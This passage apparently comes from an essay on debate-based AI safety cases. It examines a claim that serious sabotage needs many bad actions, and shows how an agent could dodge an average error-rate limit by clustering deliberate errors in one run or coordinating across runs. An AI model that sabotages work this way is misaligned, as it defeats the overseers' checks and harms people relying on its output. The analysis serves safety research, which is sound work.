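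The fourth claim requires that serious sabotage take many bad actions. Suppose it takes 10, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 percent. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and made 10 deliberate errors in the tenth would have the same average error rate. The limit on the error rate therefore has to hold within each run, and the agent must not be able to coordinate across runs. Buhl and colleagues make the cautious assumption that every error is as harmful as possible, and they recognize that their argument fails where a single mistake could be catastrophic. In a shorter version, UK AISI also says it is an open problem how far truthful answers would lead to safe actions.

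*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a finished system. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides how engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because the sketch starts with the training method and continues through deployment.

A cooperative protocol could not easily replace debate in the second claim. Rewarding agreement creates equilibria in which both models give the same wrong answer, and the rewards that favor truth in *Learning from Self-Debate* and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* need an answer key. The third claim has the same difficulty, since a deployed research agent faces questions whose answers nobody knows. The fourth claim is mostly about the setting, so it would need the same evidence under either protocol.

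Cooperative training could be more useful before debate training begins. A developer could use questions with known answers to teach a model to recognize good objections, then use debate on questions whose answers aren't known. The debate reward might gradually undo this training, as it did the instruction to be an honest broker. But the critic's behavior matters less than the solver's, and a solver that can tell good objections from bad ones should find more of its own mistakes before the critic does.
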